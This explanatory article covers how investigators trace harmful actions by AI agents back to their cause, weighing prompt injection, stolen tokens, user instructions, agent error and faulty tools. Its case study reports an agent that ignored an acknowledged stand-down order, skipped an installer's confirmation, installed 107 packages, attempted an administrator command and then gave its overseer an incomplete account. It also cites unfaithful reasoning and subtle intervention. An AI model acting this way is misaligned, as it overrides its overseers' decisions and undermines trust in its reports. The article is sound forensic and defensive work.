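| Prompt injection | The agent made the tool call from its usual machine, with its own credential and within its permissions | Text from someone else, in what the agent read beforehand, asks for that action; the data or money goes to a party the user never mentioned |
| Stolen agent token | The service accepted a genuine token and recorded the agent's usual account | A complete agent trace has no matching tool call; the request came from an address or client software the agent doesn't use |
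| Authorised person steering the agent | The agent made the tool call, and no outsider had access or planted any text | The user's own messages ask for the harmful result; the user rephrases or corrects the request when it fails |

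## How should an investigation proceed instead?

To avoid assuming a break-in, an investigator can start with the harmful action, which somebody has usually noticed, and work back to the authority for it. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) posed two basic questions: did an AI system cause the incident, and why? They had in mind systems someone built or altered to do harm, such as a delivery drone reprogrammed to drop its parcel on a person, and they tested their methods on an invented case.

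One proposed way to identify which system acted is to compare how likely the suspected system and other systems were to make the observed decisions. This likelihood ratio also works for agents, although the suspects then include people and ordinary software. Finding what triggered the action is harder when an agent has a working account, because the agent may have followed an instruction from its user or a stranger, or acted without one. The investigator also has to find out whether anyone had authorised the action.

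### Working back to the authority

Five questions lead from the harmful action to the authority for it:

1. Which credential did the request use, and why did someone issue it? The service's log may identify the token, and its owner can say whom they meant it for. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent got access to each tool, for instance from the user, from the developer or by creating an account itself. PocketOS adds another possibility, a key in a file.
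2. Does the request appear in an agent trace? A shared request number is the best match. A match in time alone may mean little if the agent was busy all day, as the ROME alerts showed. If a complete trace has no such request, something or someone else probably used the credential.
3. What instruction and material came before it? The investigator needs everything the model received, including web pages, tool results and notes from memory. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what to record when someone attacks an agent. They recommend logging what it reads from and writes to memory, and what it hands to other agents. An investigator could then follow a suspicious note back to the session in which the agent saved it.
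4. Did the action fit the task? A ticket or message gives part of the answer, and the person who set the task can supply the rest. It's better to ask that person before showing them the agent's own explanation, which could influence what they remember.
5. Did anyone use the same credential elsewhere? A thief or another agent may have used it on a different service or a different day. This search also helps to establish how far the damage extends.

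Ezell and colleagues arrange their three kinds of cause in a chain, in which the system's design and the agent's surroundings contribute to the agent's own error. This error may be one of observation, understanding, decision or execution. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour without implying a human-like mind.

If the PocketOS agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, that was an error of understanding. The readable key and the lack of a delay in Railway's API also contributed, and both were easier to fix than the model.

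### Forty-one changes of address

Suppose a mobile phone company uses an agent to handle support tickets. A customer called Ruth writes, "We've moved from 14 Harbour Street to 9 Mill Lane. Please update our address." Leon, a support employee, passes the ticket to the agent. The next day, the company finds that the agent's account changed the addresses of 41 customers to 9 Mill Lane at 10:42. Ruth is one of them, but her ticket didn't mention the other 40, who haven't moved. The company posts replacement SIM cards to the address on file, so a criminal could profit from the change.

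There are five explanations to compare:

- The agent misread the ticket and chose the other customers itself.
- Something the agent read contained an injected instruction to change them.
- Leon told the agent to change them.
- Somebody with a stolen copy of the agent's token made the changes.
- The agent asked for the right change, but a faulty tool carried out a wider one.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described a method for problems like this, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The investigator lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well the evidence in each row fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Counting the evidence in favour is less reliable, because much of it may fit the other explanations equally well.

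| Evidence | Agent error | Injected text | Leon's instruction | Stolen token | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account made the changes with a genuine token | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A sweep finds no malware on the agent's server | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent, asked afterwards, says it misread the ticket | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent trace has a tool call with the same request number as the changes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Strongly against | Fits |
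| Nothing the agent read asks it to change other customers | Fits | Strongly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Leon's only message was "Please handle this ticket" | Fits | Fits | Strongly against | Fits | Fits |
| The call gives only Ruth's customer number, with the "household" option switched on | Against | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| On a copy of the database, the same call changes the same 41 records | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly against | Fits |

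The top three rows fit every explanation, so they can't help the investigator choose one. A hurried investigator might collect only those three. The confession belongs with them because a model can write that sentence regardless of what happened.

The last two rows matter most. According to the tool's description, the "household" option covers people on the same account. Ruth had written "we", so it was reasonable for the agent to switch it on. But the test shows that the tool updates everyone with the same street address, and 14 Harbour Street is a block of flats. If the agent had chosen the other 40 customers itself, it would normally have had to name them in the call.

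Heuer also advised analysts to check how far a conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence. The conclusion here depends on the trace and the test. If the agent could edit its own trace, the trace is weaker evidence that no token was stolen. If a developer has updated the tool since the incident, the test has to use the earlier version.

The table also leaves out the possibility that two explanations are true together. Ruth may have known how the tool treats blocks of flats and written an innocent-looking ticket to get her neighbours' SIM cards. All the evidence in the table fits that too. The investigator should find out who lives at 9 Mill Lane, whether anyone has ordered SIM cards to that address, and whether similar tickets have changed other buildings.

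Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade each finding separately in an example of their own, which suits this case well:

| Finding | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked to change Ruth's household, and the tool changed 40 other customers | High | The trace and the database log agree, and the test repeats the result |
| Nobody told the agent to change the others, in a message or in planted text | Moderate | This depends on the trace being complete |
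| Ruth's request was honest | Low | Nobody has checked the new address |

### The agent that installed 107 components

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a real incident from records of this kind. A University of Cincinnati lab ran six agents, including one for daily operations (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one for oversight (Claude Opus 4.6). The operations agent recommended installing a software tool. The oversight agent objected, and the head of the lab decided to wait. The oversight agent then told the operations agent to stand down, which acknowledged the message.

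Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to the lab's technical problems. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began immediately.

When the installer asked for confirmation, the agent reran the command with a setting that skipped the question. The whole incident took about twelve minutes. The agent installed 107 skills, which are packages of instructions for using tools, and overwrote the register of the lab's 17 original skills. It also tried an administrator command, which the system blocked.

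Cuadros and Maiga match each claim to a record. The table gives a selection.

| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| The agent had received and acknowledged the order to stand down | Messages between the two agents |
| It announced the installation and began it in the same turn | Conversation log, including the first command |
| It skipped the installer's question | Shell log, with the same command before and after the change |
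| It installed 107 components and overwrote the register | Folder listing, and a comparison of the register before and after |
| It tried an administrator command | Shell log, with the refusal |
| "Continué" meant "keep talking" | Conversation log, and the speaker's usual way of talking |

The last claim has the weakest support, although it matters most for deciding whether the agent had authority. The log shows that someone wrote the word, but not what they meant by it. The paper discloses that Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident, so its reading of the word is partly a participant's interpretation. The order to stand down is better evidence because it was explicit and nobody had withdrawn it.

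The case also complicates the test for prompt injection. The forwarded thread contained installation commands for readers to copy, and the agent ran them. An investigator who found those commands in the trace just before the installation could easily have suspected an attack. But according to Cuadros and Maiga, the thread was an ordinary article for human developers. Text that describes the agent's exact action is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack if it is a public guide, so the investigator needs to find out who wrote it and for whom.

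Cuadros and Maiga don't claim that the thread caused the installation. The agent had already recommended the tool, its instructions told it both to "ask first" and to "be resourceful before asking", and nothing in the system prevented it from installing software. A single case can't separate these influences.

In the first clean-up, about 18 hours after the incident, the oversight agent found and removed one package that the operations agent had installed for the whole machine. It missed the 107 folders and the damaged register, which a forensic review found three days after the incident.

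### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Cuadros and Maiga knew their own system well, but an outside investigator would first have to find out where an agent keeps its records. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, did this for OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it carry out one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one.

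Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The session transcripts were the richest source, because they pair each tool call with its result and can include the model's reasoning. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it.

OpenClaw also records tool calls in log files, which it keeps in a temporary folder. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign that someone or something altered the transcript. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts, so an investigator who restarts it too soon may lose the chance to compare the logs with the transcript.

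Gruber and Hilgert trace an action to its origin by looking for what the agent was responding to, such as a user's message, a note from memory or a scheduled job. They then classify the action as directly instructed, based on an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or impossible to determine. The installation after "continué" would probably count as a response to an ambiguous instruction, although the agent already had a clear order not to install the tool.

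When an OpenClaw agent gives part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can record the request as a message from the "user". An investigator who reads only that transcript may blame a person for something the first agent decided to ask for. The investigator has to find the first agent's transcript to see where the request came from.

OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text that the model received before each action. This is a serious gap in a case like the OpenClaw email deletions, where the question was whether an instruction had dropped out of the conversation. The transcript does mark where a summary replaced earlier messages, so an investigator could at least tell whether the instruction might have been lost that way.

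Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one Linux system and examined only the disk. OpenClaw changes quickly, so the locations they found may change. Their method of comparing the disk before and after an action would still work on a newer version.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

An investigator may have to read hundreds of tool calls to find where a run went wrong. Researchers are trying to automate this search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. They define the failing step as follows:

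```
A step is decisive if:  the run failed, and
                        it would have succeeded
                        had that step been correct.

The failing step is the earliest decisive step.
```

Three experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each marking the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

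Newer methods do much better. The table compares step accuracy on the benchmark's two parts. The original results are as given in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), and the results with Claude Opus 5 are from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

| Type of agent team | Original result, 2025 | With Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
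|---|---|---|
| Assembled by an algorithm | 25.5% | 55.2% |
| Built by hand | 8.8% | 29.3% |

The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues generally averaged results from tests with and without the correct answer to the task, while the newer method was tested without it.

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark in which researchers inserted the errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already solve nearly all of them. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to rank the records in each run by their wording. The system found the exact step in 88.5% of the Who&When Pro failures, but in only 27.1% of those in TraceElephant, a collection of naturally occurring failures.

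Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. TraceElephant has about 27 steps per run and Who&When Pro about 6 records, so TraceElephant has more wrong answers to choose from. The system also had only 218 failures to learn from in TraceElephant, compared with thousands in Who&When Pro. The drop therefore can't all come from the difference between inserted and natural errors. The lower figure is still more relevant to an investigator, because real incidents are natural failures and often long.

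*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that some programs may score well by learning where in a run the failing step usually falls, without analyzing what happened in the run. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing by position.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several defensible causes, and that tests that accept only one have made models look worse than they are. In Ruth's case, one expert might blame the tool's code, another its misleading description, and a third the agent's use of the household option.

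These benchmarks mostly concern agents that failed to complete a task. An agent that causes harm may complete its task, and in that case correcting a step wouldn't turn failure into success. The software is probably most useful for choosing which steps to read first, though on natural failures its first choice would be wrong about three times in four.

### Evidence the investigator can't reach

Sometimes the investigator can't see the trace. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can inspect the training data and find that someone has poisoned it. The firm can rule out some causes by examining its prompts, documents and tool calls. A regulator who sees only the inputs and outputs can show that the assistant behaved badly, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in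 the material it was given.

The regulator may also be testing a different model, because the developer can update or withdraw the original after the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that developers provide a verifiable, timestamped record linking each action to the exact version and settings that produced it. No standard way to do this exists yet, so for now a regulator's report should state that the model may have changed.

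Investigators also have limited time to obtain records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to keep none. European law requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

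Rerunning the task isn't a reliable substitute for missing records, because the result may differ. Gruber and Hilgert found that when they asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. Runs differed even when the researchers held constant the conditions they could control.

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 out of 20 runs. The probability that ten reruns will all avoid the mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten clean reruns would be poor evidence that the agent hadn't made it in the original run. If a rerun repeats the harm, it shows that the agent can behave that way, but the original incident may still have had another cause.

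Ordinary software is easier to test. In Ruth's case, the investigator could repeat the tool call without the model and get the same 41 changes every time.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the agent gave what many people would call a confession. Investigators have to check that answer against the records, as they do any answer a model gives after the event.

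The Cincinnati agent gave two different explanations. In its first message to the oversight agent, it reported that the installation had failed because a necessary program was missing. It didn't mention that nobody had approved the installation. When the head of the lab questioned it later, it wrote that the article had persuaded it to override a direct order and called this a "catastrophic error".

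Cuadros and Maiga recommend structured questioning because the second account revealed more about what had gone wrong. That account also matches the logs more closely. But as they acknowledge, the questions shaped the answers, and an agent may simply agree with an interviewer who already has a theory. The logs give good reason to believe that the agent broke the order, but nothing in them supports its description of being persuaded.

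Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is usually better evidence than an explanation it gives later. In the Gemini experiment described by Lynch and colleagues, the agent wrote that it should intervene subtly, then did so. The recorded reasoning may still be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert note that the developers of Claude and Gemini supply summaries and keep the full version encrypted.

The full version can also leave out what influenced the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions and looking at cases where a model had used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are old, and hints in an exam differ from instructions in an email, so the percentages may not apply to a current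 agent.

The result still matters for suspected injections. Suppose a trace contains planted text that the agent never mentions in its reasoning. If agents mention such text in only 25% of the cases where it influences them, the chance of no mention is 75% if the text influenced the agent and close to 100% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 in favour of the text having had no effect, which is too weak for an investigator to rule out an injection.

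Written reasoning is more useful when it contains a claim the investigator can check. If the agent in Ruth's case had written "the household option will include her husband", the investigator could look for a husband on the account. Gruber and Hilgert cite a 2026 study by Michelet and colleagues in which access to a model's full reasoning helped people check its work on forensic tasks. Investigators can check such claims even when they can't assume the reasoning is complete.

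### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

A company often has to act before anyone knows the cause. A measure that stops one kind of incident may do nothing about another.

| Cause | What helps | What may leave the cause in place |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Stop the agent, then change its permissions or instructions | Rebuilding the machine and restarting the same agent |
| Injected text | Stop the agent, then remove the text from documents, mailboxes and memory | Replacing the agent's token |
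| A user's instruction | Suspend that person's access while finding out what they meant | Replacing the agent |
| Stolen token | Revoke the token and find out how the thief got it | Stopping the agent |
| Faulty tool | Switch off the tool for everyone | Stopping one of the agents that use it |
| Malware on the machine | Isolate and rebuild the machine, and replace every credential it held | Revoking one token |

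If the harm is continuing and the cause is unknown, a sensible first step is to revoke the token and stop the agent. Revoking the token cuts off a thief, and stopping the agent keeps it from continuing with another key it might find. The company can restore access if the access turns out to have been harmless. Someone should record the token's identifier and permissions before revoking it, since the service may not display them afterwards.

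Stopping the agent can destroy evidence that exists only in the computer's memory, including the text the model was working from. If the agent is no longer doing damage, investigators should copy this evidence before stopping it. They should then copy the trace, the logs, the agent's memory files and settings, and the documents it read, and record the versions of the model and tools. They should not ask the agent to repair the damage at this stage, because it could overwrite files they need.

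Rebuilding the machine should wait until those copies are safe. It's the right remedy for malware, but it would erase OpenClaw's transcripts. If Ruth's phone company had wiped the agent's server on the first morning, it could have lost the record of the tool call, which specified only her household. The faulty tool would still have been running and could have moved another block of flats.
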